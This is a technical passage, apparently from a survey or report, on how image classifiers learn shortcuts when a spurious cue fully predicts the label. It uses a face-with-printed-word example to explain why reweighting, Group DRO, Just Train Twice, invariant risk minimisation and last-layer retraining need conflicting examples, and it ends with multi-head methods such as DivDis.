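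Networks can also pick up cues that people cannot see. Stojnić and colleagues found that as they strengthened the link between ImageNet categories and JPEG compression, the backbone's output also contained more information about resizing and camera make, neither of which they had linked to the categories. The network had apparently become sensitive to fine pixel traces in general.

### Texture against shape

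An earlier experiment on already-trained networks made conflict images popular. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software that repaints one picture in the style of another. A ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. People mostly went by shape. But the same kind of network learned to use shape when trained on pictures repainted in random styles, so the preference for texture did not come from its design alone.

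Networks trained on ImageNet might prefer texture because it predicts the labels better than shape does, but nobody knows how predictive each cue is in that dataset. In Hermann and Lampinen's controlled tests, where texture and shape were equally predictive, networks preferred shape. Networks do not rank cues such as texture and shape in a fixed order across datasets.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture result itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures contained colour and pieces of outline, and covered the background as well as the object, which raised the availability of texture in Hermann and colleagues' terms. The human participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

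Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the altered pictures into 16 categories. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

| | Shape disrupted, 3×3 grid | Shape disrupted, 6×6 grid | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
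|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Vision transformer (DeiT) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |

They concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. Comparisons between columns are unreliable because the changes were not equally severe. By the researchers' measures, shuffling on a 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that modern training more than doubled how much performance a ResNet-50 kept under the finer shuffling, and that ViT did about as well as that ResNet.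 The training method can matter as much as the choice between a transformer and an older design.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise how researchers score the older cue-conflict images. The usual score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet, recognised only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures when they could answer with any ImageNet label. Restricting the possible answers raised these figures to 20% and 30%, partly because some failures to recognise anything then looked like preferences.

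Kim and colleagues replaced the earlier test images with 6,000 new ones that isolate either a shape or a texture, in categories that are easy for both people and networks. Human agreement on textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.29 with the old images to 0.80 with the new ones. Networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, but these came from different categories, so the gap does not directly measure preference.

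These criticisms weaken the claim that image networks are inherently biased toward texture. They apply less to the experiments by Shah, Scimeca and Hermann, which fixed how well each cue predicted the label in the training data. There is little controlled evidence on vision transformers. Scimeca and colleagues found the same strong preference for colour in one small transformer, and Burgert and colleagues did not train their transformers on equally predictive cues.

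### An inference about the word and the smile

None of these experiments set a printed word against a facial expression, so any prediction for HappyFaces is an inference. Both cues have a predictivity of 1 in the labelled photographs, so which one a network prefers should depend on their availability. The word is probably more available, because "HAPPY" and "SAD" consist of the same few letters every time, while a smile changes with the face, the lighting and the angle of the head. In the most similar test, which used stacked pictures, networks relied entirely on written digits rather than photographs of vehicles. An ordinary single-head classifier trained from scratch should therefore mostly follow the word and classify an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" as happy.

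Networks might rely more on a broad smile than on small, faint lettering in varying typefaces and positions, mainly because smiles are fairly easy to detect. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks to label celebrity photographs as "attractive", smiling was the shortcut, and the networks relied on it more than its predictivity justified.

A developer could check the inference with little computation before training the classifier. One test, following Scimeca and colleagues, is to find the smallest network that can learn the words alone and the smallest that can learn the expressions alone. Another, following Hermann and Lampinen, is to compare how well a linear classifier can read each cue from an untrained network. If a smaller network can learn the expressions and the linear classifier reads them better, the developer should reverse the prediction.

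## What a single output head does when word and face conflict

A single-head classifier trained on HappyFaces gives only one answer for an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY". In the worked example with two cues, it answers "happy" with almost the same confidence as for a smiling face. The head adds the cues together, so its output doesn't show that they conflicted.

### From image to confidence

Suppose the backbone outputs the two numbers from that example, 3 or −3 for the word and 1 or −1 for the expression. Training has given the head a weight of 1.5 for the word and 0.5 for the expression, the same ratio of 3 to 1. The last column of the table shows a smiling face with fainter lettering and a slighter smile.

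| | Smiling, "HAPPY" | Not smiling, "HAPPY" | Slight smile, faint "HAPPY" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone's number for the word | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Backbone's number for the expression | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Word's contribution to the score | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Expression's contribution to the score | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Score | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Probability of "happy" | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

Most networks give each label its own score and turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If the conflict image scores 2 for "happy" and −2 for "sad", a difference of 4, softmax gives

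P(happy) = e² / (e² + e⁻²) ≈ 0.982

The second and third images get exactly the same output, although the cues conflict in one and agree in the other, so someone who sees only the probability cannot tell the two images apart.

The probability reflects how far an image lies from the classifier's boundary, the line where the score is zero. This distance is the size of the score divided by √(w₁² + w₂²), about 3.2 for the first image and 2.5 for the second. A large distance means that a small change to the backbone's numbers would not change the answer, but it does not show that the boundary is in the right place. A classifier that used only the expression would have a different boundary, with the conflict image on the other side.

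If the labels could stand for either the word or the face, the probability that "happy" is correct for this image equals the probability that the developer meant the word. A confidence of 98.2% is therefore justified only if the developer is 98.2% likely to have meant the word, and the labels contain no evidence for that. Further training makes the mismatch worse. The conflict image's score is always four fifths of the aligned image's, so when confidence on aligned images reaches 99.9%, confidence on conflict images reaches 99.6%.

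Real networks can add cues in much the same way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, gave a network trained on Waterbirds three versions of each test picture: the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The bird and background scores added up to roughly the score for the whole picture.

### More copies or more heads

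One possible repair is to train several classifiers separately, as an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This can help only if the classifiers disagree on conflict images, but classifiers trained in the same way tend to rely on the same cue.

Lee and colleagues tested a two-member ensemble on Waterbirds-CC, the version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background are completely correlated. Its worst-group accuracy was 34.8%, rising to 36.0% when they used labelled target images to select the better member. If one member had relied on the bird and the other on the background, selection should have raised accuracy a great deal. The gain of 1.2 points is about the size of the uncertainty in either figure.

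Random guessing would score 50%, and a network that used only the background would score 0%, so these networks made some use of the bird. The second member is probably not the reason. A single network scored 7.0% in another of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, but Kirichenko and colleagues got 31.9% and 38.4% from single networks trained without any mismatched birds. Training settings may explain much of the difference between these scores. On standard Waterbirds, a tenfold increase in weight decay lowered one network's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 24.1%.

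Ensemble members can also all rely on the same mixture of cues. In a toy task with three input numbers, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained networks each relied roughly equally on all three.

A cheaper option is to add a second head to the same backbone. If both heads train with the usual loss, the total is

L(first head) + L(second head)

Each term depends on only one head's predictions, so no term penalizes the heads for agreeing. In the worked example, both heads approach the 3-to-1 ratio whatever their starting weights, and both classify the conflict image as happy.

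Training still needs a signal that rewards the heads for giving different answers where the rules conflict. Labelled HappyFaces photographs cannot provide it, because both heads must give the same answer on all of them. The signal has to come from conflict images, which do not need labels. DivDis uses unlabelled target images in this way.

### Letting the classifier abstain

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that forcing a model to answer encourages shortcuts. Most language tasks have a fixed list of labels, and the model must choose one even if the text doesn't determine the answer. An unsure model has "nothing to lose" by guessing, and it can base its guess on a spurious correlation. They suggest letting models abstain or ask the user for more information, and expect such models to rely less on spurious correlations.

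Schwartz and Stanovsky's example is a sentence by someone who was greatly surprised that a film differed from what they had expected. The writer might be pleased or disappointed. A language model trained to classify film reviews labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods of tracing the prediction each put "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that one example doesn't show how common the problem is, and they did not test whether the option to abstain makes models rely less on shortcuts. They also think a default guess is often useful. For example, someone who asks about "the president" usually means the current one.

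The argument applies less well to HappyFaces because the logarithmic loss penalizes bad guesses. If an image is equally likely to be happy or sad, 98.2% confidence in either answer gives an average loss of 2.02, while 50% confidence gives only 0.69. Training on such images would teach a classifier to be less confident about them. But the word is enough to predict the label of every training photograph, so training never rewards lower confidence. The classifier would not learn to use an extra "don't know" answer either, unless someone supplied examples of when to give it.

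A developer can also add abstention after training by setting a threshold and ignoring every prediction with lower confidence. In the worked example, a threshold at a score of 4.5 would reject every conflict image and keep every aligned one, because aligned images score 5 and conflict images score 4. Real images vary more, so suppose the strength of the word's input follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. The same threshold would then reject about 71% of conflict images and 29% of aligned ones. At a mix rate of 10%, nearly four fifths of the rejected images would be aligned, and the classifier would still follow the word on the conflict images it didn't reject.

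Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds below which a model abstains, using five datasets with known shortcuts. As the models abstained more often, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but worst-group accuracy fell on the CelebA hair colour task. On a chest X-ray dataset, a set of online comments and Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, while accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. Results were similar when confidence was measured from repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off.

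Abstention can lower a group's accuracy when the classifier is confidently wrong about much of the group. Suppose an answer's margin is the classifier's confidence in it, made negative if the answer is wrong. If the margins in a group follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, the classifier is right on 31% of the group. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 2, it is right on only 18% of the cases it still answers. Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups in their datasets contained disproportionately many confident mistakes. Abstention helped all groups once a different training method had made their accuracies similar, but that method needed group labels.

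### Detecting unusual images

Another possible safeguard is a detector that flags images unlike the training data. Conflict images are hard to flag because the word and the expression are each familiar, and only the combination is new.

Ming, Yin and Li (2021) found in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* that out-of-distribution detection became much worse as the correlation between spurious features and labels in the training set grew stronger. This is discouraging for HappyFaces, where the correlation is complete. But the finding concerns unusual inputs in general, so it is only indirect evidence about new combinations of familiar cues.

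The worked example suggests that a detector would need access to the backbone's numbers, and that those numbers would need to retain enough information about the expression. The classifier's score alone could not distinguish the conflict image from the smiling face with faint lettering. The backbone's numbers could work better because they place the conflict image at (3, −1), a distance of 2 from the nearest training images at (3, 1). If the backbone represented expressions only a tenth as strongly, that distance would shrink to 0.2, and small differences in lettering could hide it.

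### Is the head or the backbone at fault?

Whether the backbone has learned to recognise expressions also matters for repairing the classifier. If it has, and the head merely gives them too little weight, a new head could solve the problem. If it has not, no head can recover the information.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from every group. They left the rest of the network unchanged. In the worked example, such a set would contain all four combinations of word and expression, labeled by expression. The word would no longer predict the label, so the new head would rely on the expression.

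The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the original networks, the networks with a new last layer, and networks trained from scratch on the balanced images.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| All layers retrained from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The balanced images alone were not enough to train a good network, so the new last layer must have used information already in the backbone. Much of the failure on these datasets came from the original head, though replacing it lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

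Later studies limit this conclusion. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for retraining and testing.

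| | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The new head found more cancers but made more mistakes on benign lesions without a patch. It also did much better on malignant lesions with a pasted patch than on those without one. This may be because it learned to recognise the pasted patches, which would be a new shortcut.

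Le and colleagues then examined individual numbers in the backbone's output. Some depended only on the lesion and some mainly on the patch. Others depended on the lesion when it appeared alone, but on the patch when one was present. A new head can change the weight of such a mixed number but cannot separate its two cues. The evidence comes from heatmaps, which the researchers acknowledge may be inaccurate.

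Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that the quality of a backbone's features also depends heavily on its architecture and pretraining. Ordinary training produced features about as good as those from methods designed to reduce shortcuts. In the experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, networks pretrained on ImageNet reached 92.9% on Waterbirds with a new last layer, compared with 53.9% for networks that started from random parameters. On CelebA, which has many more images, the scores were closer, at 88.3% and 85.0%.

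The images used to train the new head matter as well. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out images seemed to be as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains mainly to a better balance between groups, which some methods had introduced indirectly. Its experiments did not support the initial hypothesis that the gains came from how networks compress their training images. When the held-out images had the same balance of groups as the training set, retraining did not improve on ordinary training. Held-out images from the labelled HappyFaces set are all aligned, so training a new head on them would not favour the expression any more than the original training did.

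### What remains after a complete correlation

Most of these successes come from training sets with exceptions to the shortcut, which push the backbone toward learning the intended cue. HappyFaces has no exceptions, so a good result on standard Waterbirds doesn't show that a HappyFaces backbone would learn expressions.

The neglected cue seems to survive in networks trained on Waterbirds, but most of what a new last layer uses could come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds without any mismatched birds and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on birds against grey. With a new last layer, a network trained without mismatched birds reached 89.9% on the normal test images. These networks had started from ImageNet parameters, however, and a backbone trained only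 on ImageNet reached 88.7% with a new last layer.

The researchers also removed blond men, the smallest group, from CelebA, and a new last layer still brought worst-group accuracy to 89.0%. The remaining images included women with and without blond hair, so gender and hair color were not completely correlated, and a network could not classify the images correctly by gender alone.

The stacked images are a better test because the networks started from random parameters. The digit on top was again the shortcut, and Kirichenko and colleagues used three kinds of picture underneath. With a complete correlation, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three. The researchers then trained a new head to classify the lower pictures.

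Success on this test doesn't prove that the backbone learned the lower picture during training, because features learned for one kind of image often work on another. As a control, the researchers trained a backbone on the top digits alone and gave it a new head in the same way.

| Lower picture | New head after training with a complete correlation | New head on a backbone trained only on the top digits |
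|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 or 9 | 99% | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | similar to the control | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | similar to the control | 61.4% |

Handwritten digits were the only lower pictures about which the network clearly learned something it wouldn't have learned from the top digits. For cars and trucks, the most complex of the three kinds of picture, the backbone was about as useful as one never trained on vehicles. When the shortcut was wrong in 1% of the training images, the new heads beat the control on all three kinds and came close to the best accuracy the researchers could get.

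In a similar experiment with coloured digits, accuracy declined gradually as colour and category became more closely correlated. The researchers divided the digits into five categories and assigned each category a colour. With a new last layer, worst-group accuracy was 93.8% when the colour matched the category in 80% of the training images, 91.6% at 95%, and 77.3% when it always matched. Although the original head scored 0% in the last case, the new layer's accuracy shows that the backbone still contained a good deal of information about the digits. The experiment had no control like the one for stacked images, so it is unclear how much of this information came from learning the digits and how much from general-purpose features.

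The two-layer simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest why exceptions to the correlation matter so much. A new head can work by giving more weight to neurons that have learned the intended rule separately from the shortcut, but it has little to reweight when a nearly complete correlation has suppressed that rule.

Replacing the head also requires labelled conflict images, which the HappyFaces benchmark doesn't provide. Lee and colleagues tried the method on Waterbirds-CC with 4 to 128 labelled target images. It made better use of these images than adding them to the ordinary training set did, but with 128 it still did worse than DivDis with four.

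## Why reweighting methods need images that break the correlation

When a labelled training set contains a few conflict images, a developer can give them extra weight during training. Several training methods build on this idea and do well on Waterbirds and CelebA. None of them work when the correlation is complete, because the labelled data then contain no conflict images to emphasise.

### A worked example with 50 conflict images

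Suppose a labelled set contains 950 aligned faces and 50 conflict faces, and every label matches the expression. The word rule misclassifies the 50 conflict faces, so its error rate is only 5%.

Reweighting multiplies the loss of each image by a weight, usually the inverse of its group's share of the training set. If ℓᵢ is the loss on image i and p(gᵢ) is the share of images in its group, the objective is

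L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ) / p(gᵢ)

An aligned face has a weight of 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and a conflict face has a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. Each conflict face therefore counts 19 times as much as an aligned one, so the 50 conflict faces together have as much influence as the 950 aligned faces. The word rule's weighted error rises to 50%, while the expression rule's stays at zero.

The earlier example with two cues shows how this affects gradient descent. The word's input was three times as large as the expression's, and the weights on both cues started at zero. The table gives the size of the first slopes, divided by the total weight of the images.

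| Training set | Word slope | Expression slope |
|---|---|---|
| 950 aligned, 50 conflict, no weights | 1.35 | 0.5 |
| 950 aligned, 50 conflict, weight of 19 on each conflict image | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 aligned, any weights | 1.5 | 0.5 |

When the conflict images have a loss weight of 19, they lower the classifier's weight on the word by exactly as much as the aligned images raise it. The classifier's weight on the word therefore stays at zero throughout training, and the classifier learns only from the expression. Without the extra loss weight, the classifier gets the conflict images wrong for roughly the first 200 steps at a step size of 0.1. It then starts to get them right because the expression is the only input that fits every label.

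If the set has no conflict images, the weight of 19 has no loss to multiply. The developer can still give some aligned images more weight than others, but every aligned image raises the two cues' weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so the classifier still relies on the word more than the other cue, to the same degree.

### Why large networks can defeat the weights

Even when conflict images are available, reweighting can fail in a network large enough to memorise them. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different widths on CelebA with the reweighted loss. The narrowest network misclassified some training images but had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks wide enough to fit every training image scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, a small model reached 73.4%, while models that fit every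 training image reached at most 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

A linear classifier that can fit every training image approaches the maximum-margin solution as it trains. Group weights affect the course of training but not this solution, so the reweighted classifier and the ordinary one converge to the same result.

That end point can favour the shortcut. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the conflict images, whereas one that uses a noisy intended cue has to memorise a fixed fraction of all images. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear setting, the squared length of the weights grows with the number of conflict images for the shortcut classifier and with the size of the whole training set for the other. When conflict images are rare, the shortcut classifier therefore has the shorter weights. Puli and colleagues later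 reached a similar conclusion for an intended cue without noise.

The 2020 paper also tested subsampling, which discards images at random from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This keeps only 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds, but a large network trained on the subsampled CelebA images had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%, about ten points more than the best reweighted network, with nearly the same average accuracy. Unlike weighting, discarding images changes which solution is shortest. In the worked example, subsampling would keep 50 aligned and 50 conflict faces. If the correlation were complete, the smallest group would have no images, so subsampling would keep none.

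### Group DRO

Fixed weights reflect the size of each group, but a small group can be easy to learn and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) sets the weights by the loss instead. If group g has n_g training images, the objective is

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the images in g

Training minimizes the loss of the worst group. The version in the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step, it multiplies the current group's weight by an exponential of its loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and uses them to update the network. In the worked example, a network that classifies faces by the word has a high loss on both kinds of conflict face, so their weights grow until the network improves on them.

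With no conflict faces, two of the four groups are empty (n_g = 0), so their average loss is 0/0, which is undefined. The maximum then covers only smiling faces marked "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces marked "SAD", and the word rule classifies both groups perfectly. A refinement of the method adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant, because networks overfit small groups more. For an empty group, this term is infinite whatever the parameters are, so it can't guide training either.

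Group DRO's performance also depends on whether the model memorises its training images. The table compares group DRO with ordinary training under three settings from the 2019 paper. Strong weight decay was 10,000 times the standard value on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Early stopping means ending training after a few passes through the data.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
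|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under the standard settings, the networks fit nearly every training image in every group, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero and Group DRO had little to improve. It helped somewhat on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. Strong regularisation prevents a perfect fit, so the network gets some training images wrong. In ordinary training, these errors fall in the small groups, because those groups barely affect the average loss. Group DRO prevents this by minimising the worst group's loss.

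When the correlation is complete, the problem in the first row occurs even if the network memorises nothing. The word rule brings the loss close to zero in every group that has images, and stronger regularisation does not push the network towards a different rule.

After a wider search for good settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Fixed weights reached 88.0% and 83.3%, and ordinary training reached 63.7% and 47.8%, so much of the benefit on these two datasets comes from reweighting itself. On MultiNLI, a sentence-pair dataset, fixed weights did slightly worse than ordinary training, at 64.8% against 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

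### Just Train Twice

Group DRO requires someone to record the group of every training image, such as the background behind each bird. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, replaced these records with the mistakes of a first network. They train a network in the ordinary way for a limited time and collect the training images it gets wrong in an error set E:

E = { i : f₁(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ }

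They then train a second network from the beginning with a weight of λ on every image in E:

J(θ) = λ Σ ℓᵢ(θ) over images in E + Σ ℓᵢ(θ) over all other images

In the worked example, a first network that predicts from the word misclassifies all 50 conflict faces and no others. Setting λ to 19 then reproduces the balanced weights without any labels marking faces as aligned or conflicting.

If the correlation is complete, a first network that follows the word makes no mistakes, so E is empty, the first sum disappears, and the second network trains on the ordinary loss. Stopping the first network earlier would leave some mistakes, but all on aligned images, which support the word rule as much as the expression rule. Liu and colleagues limit the first stage partly because a network that trains for too long can memorise the training images and leave E empty, even when some of those images break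 the correlation.

How useful the error set is depends on the mix rate of the training data. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derived the share of conflict images in it. Let r be the mix rate, and let ε be the probability that the first network departs from the shortcut, assumed equal for both kinds of image. The share is

r(1 − ε) / (r(1 − ε) + (1 − r)ε)

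When ε is 2%, conflict images make up 72% of the error set at a mix rate of 5%, about a third at 1%, and about 5% at 0.1%. At a mix rate of zero, the error set contains no conflict images for any positive ε.

Real error sets are messier than the formula suggests. On Waterbirds, the set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but the group sizes and error rates imply that conflict images of both kinds made up only about 45% of it. Most of the rest were waterbirds on water, which are aligned but have the rarer label. When Liu and colleagues removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Part of the method's success therefore comes from balancing the two labels rather than finding exceptions to the shortcut.

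### The group labels needed for tuning

Just Train Twice needs no group labels on its training images, but it uses them on the validation images to choose settings such as the length of the first stage, the weight λ and the strength of regularisation. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy, as intended, and when they were chosen by average accuracy. Learning from Failure is an earlier method that trains two networks at the same time.

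| | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | not given | 47.2% | not given |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | not given | 88.9% | not given |

Just Train Twice tuned on average accuracy does worse than ordinary training tuned on worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that tuning on average accuracy tends to select weaker regularisation and longer training, the conditions under which weights lose their effect. More generally, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in regression models, there is a trade-off between reliance on a spurious cue and loss on test data that resemble the training data. A developer who selects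 for low average loss may therefore be selecting for the shortcut.

The validation set can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with 119 labelled Waterbirds images, a tenth of the usual number, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But the images must include every group, so held-out photographs from the labelled part of HappyFaces would not work.

Some methods also avoid group labels during validation. Garg and colleagues build a tree of heads on one backbone. After each round of training, they send the images that the network classified correctly to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" branch, and give each branch its own head. To choose the tree's depth, they sort the validation images by predicted branch and use the lowest branch accuracy as a stand-in for worst-group accuracy.

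The hard branches captured 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men in CelebA, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions photographed without a coloured patch. Garg and colleagues report worst-group accuracies that match or approach those of the best competing methods. In their results, methods that use group labels reached up to 92.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. This is good evidence that a developer can manage without group labels when the data contain exceptions. The method doesn't help when there are no exceptions, because it too relies on the first network's mistakes to sort the images. The software merges a hard branch with too few images into its easy neighbour, so a first network with no errors would leave the tree with one branch per label, like an ordinary classifier.

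Methods still commonly use group labels. Two other papers from 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* and *SAGE*, sort the methods they compare by whether each method uses group labels for training or validation.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, looked for cues whose link to the label stays the same across several training sets, called environments, which might come from different hospitals or countries. In their example, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one environment and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies, so a classifier should not rely on it.

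Let Φ be the backbone, w the head and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. The objective is

min over Φ and w of Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), such that w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every environment e

In words, the backbone should produce numbers for which one and the same head is the best possible in every environment. This is hard to compute, so the practical version fixes the head at w = 1 and adds a penalty:

min over Φ of Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ( dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1 )² ]

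The slope in the penalty measures how much an environment's loss would change if the predictions became slightly more or less confident. The slope is zero in every environment only when the same level of confidence works best in all of them.

Suppose the word matches the label in 90% of one set of faces and 80% of another, and the backbone outputs only the word, as +3 or −3. For an image containing "HAPPY", the best head for the first set gives "happy" a probability of 90%, which requires a weight of 0.73. The best head for the second set gives it 80%, which requires a weight of 0.46. No single weight is best for both sets, so the constraint rules out this backbone. If the word matches the label in every image of both sets, a larger weight is always better for both, and a backbone that outputs only the word satisfies the constraint just as well as one that outputs only the expression.

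Dividing the labelled HappyFaces photographs into more environments would therefore not help. The correlation can differ in strength between two environments only if at least one of them contains conflict images. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random subsets of one dataset do not count as different environments.

They tested invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits like those that Pezeshki and colleagues later used, with the training images split into two environments. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. They also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits any classifier that ignores colour to 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test, while invariant risk minimisation reached 70.8% and 66.9%.

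The test had two environments and one unwanted cue. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that the number of environments relative to the number of unwanted cues matters. They analysed a linear model with unlimited data, in which some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others vary between environments. Invariant risk minimization finds the right classifier if there are more environments than varying features, and otherwise it relies on varying features. For nonlinear models, they proved that a classifier can come close to satisfying the objective and still have almost no accuracy when the unwanted correlations reverse. An X-ray contains many traces of its hospital, so data from several hospitals may not be enough, even when the correlation differs between them.

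### What happens when the correlation is complete

Lee and colleagues compared ordinary training, Group DRO and Just Train Twice on the stacked images of digits and vehicles, with the vehicle as the intended cue. The target images combined digits and vehicles freely, so guessing would score 50%, and none of the three methods did better.

DivDis, which trains two heads to give different answers on unlabelled target images, scored over 75%. The comparison is uneven because DivDis also received unlabelled images with all four combinations and one labelled target image for choosing between the heads. The other methods were not designed to use such images. The DivDis score therefore reflects the extra information as much as the algorithm.

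The researchers then added conflict images to the labelled set in stages, until its mixture matched that of the target images. The gap closed, and the methods reached similar accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that the missing conflict images caused the failure, because the networks and the task stayed the same.

Results on Waterbirds-CC, whose labelled data has no mismatched birds, support the same conclusion. Worst-group accuracy was 7.0% with ordinary training, 26.5% with Just Train Twice and 47.1% with Group DRO, while guessing would give 50%. Group DRO's higher figure cannot come from giving conflict images more weight, because the labelled data has none. Regularisation or a better balance between the two labels might explain it. Group DRO's average accuracy was 55.6%, which suggests the classifier was not far from guessing.

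The same researchers also built four tasks from CelebA by pairing attributes and removing every face on which the two disagreed. Group DRO's results varied greatly between tasks. When the label was wavy hair and the shortcut was high cheekbones, its worst-group accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 67.1% for DivDis. When the label was heavy make-up and the shortcut was big lips, Group DRO scored 21.7% and ordinary training 23.0%. Wavy hair may be easier for a network to learn than high cheekbones, in which case the networks would have favoured the intended cue anyway. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) also reports that methods tested on milder correlations fail in its experiments, where the spurious cue is fully predictive.

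## Training several heads to learn different rules

Two heads trained with the usual loss both learn to rely on the word, because that loss doesn't reward them for giving different answers. Three related methods train every head to fit the labelled source images and add a loss that pushes the heads to disagree on unlabelled target images. A person then labels a few target images, and the developer keeps the head whose answers match those labels.

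In HappyFaces, two heads can fit the labels and still disagree on conflict images. If one head follows the word on those images, the other may learn to follow the expression.

### Three losses that reward disagreement

The methods differ mainly in how much disagreement they demand. DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate", trains the heads to be statistically independent. Let p(a, b) be the share of target images on which one head answers a and the other answers b. The mutual information between the heads is

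I = Σ p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

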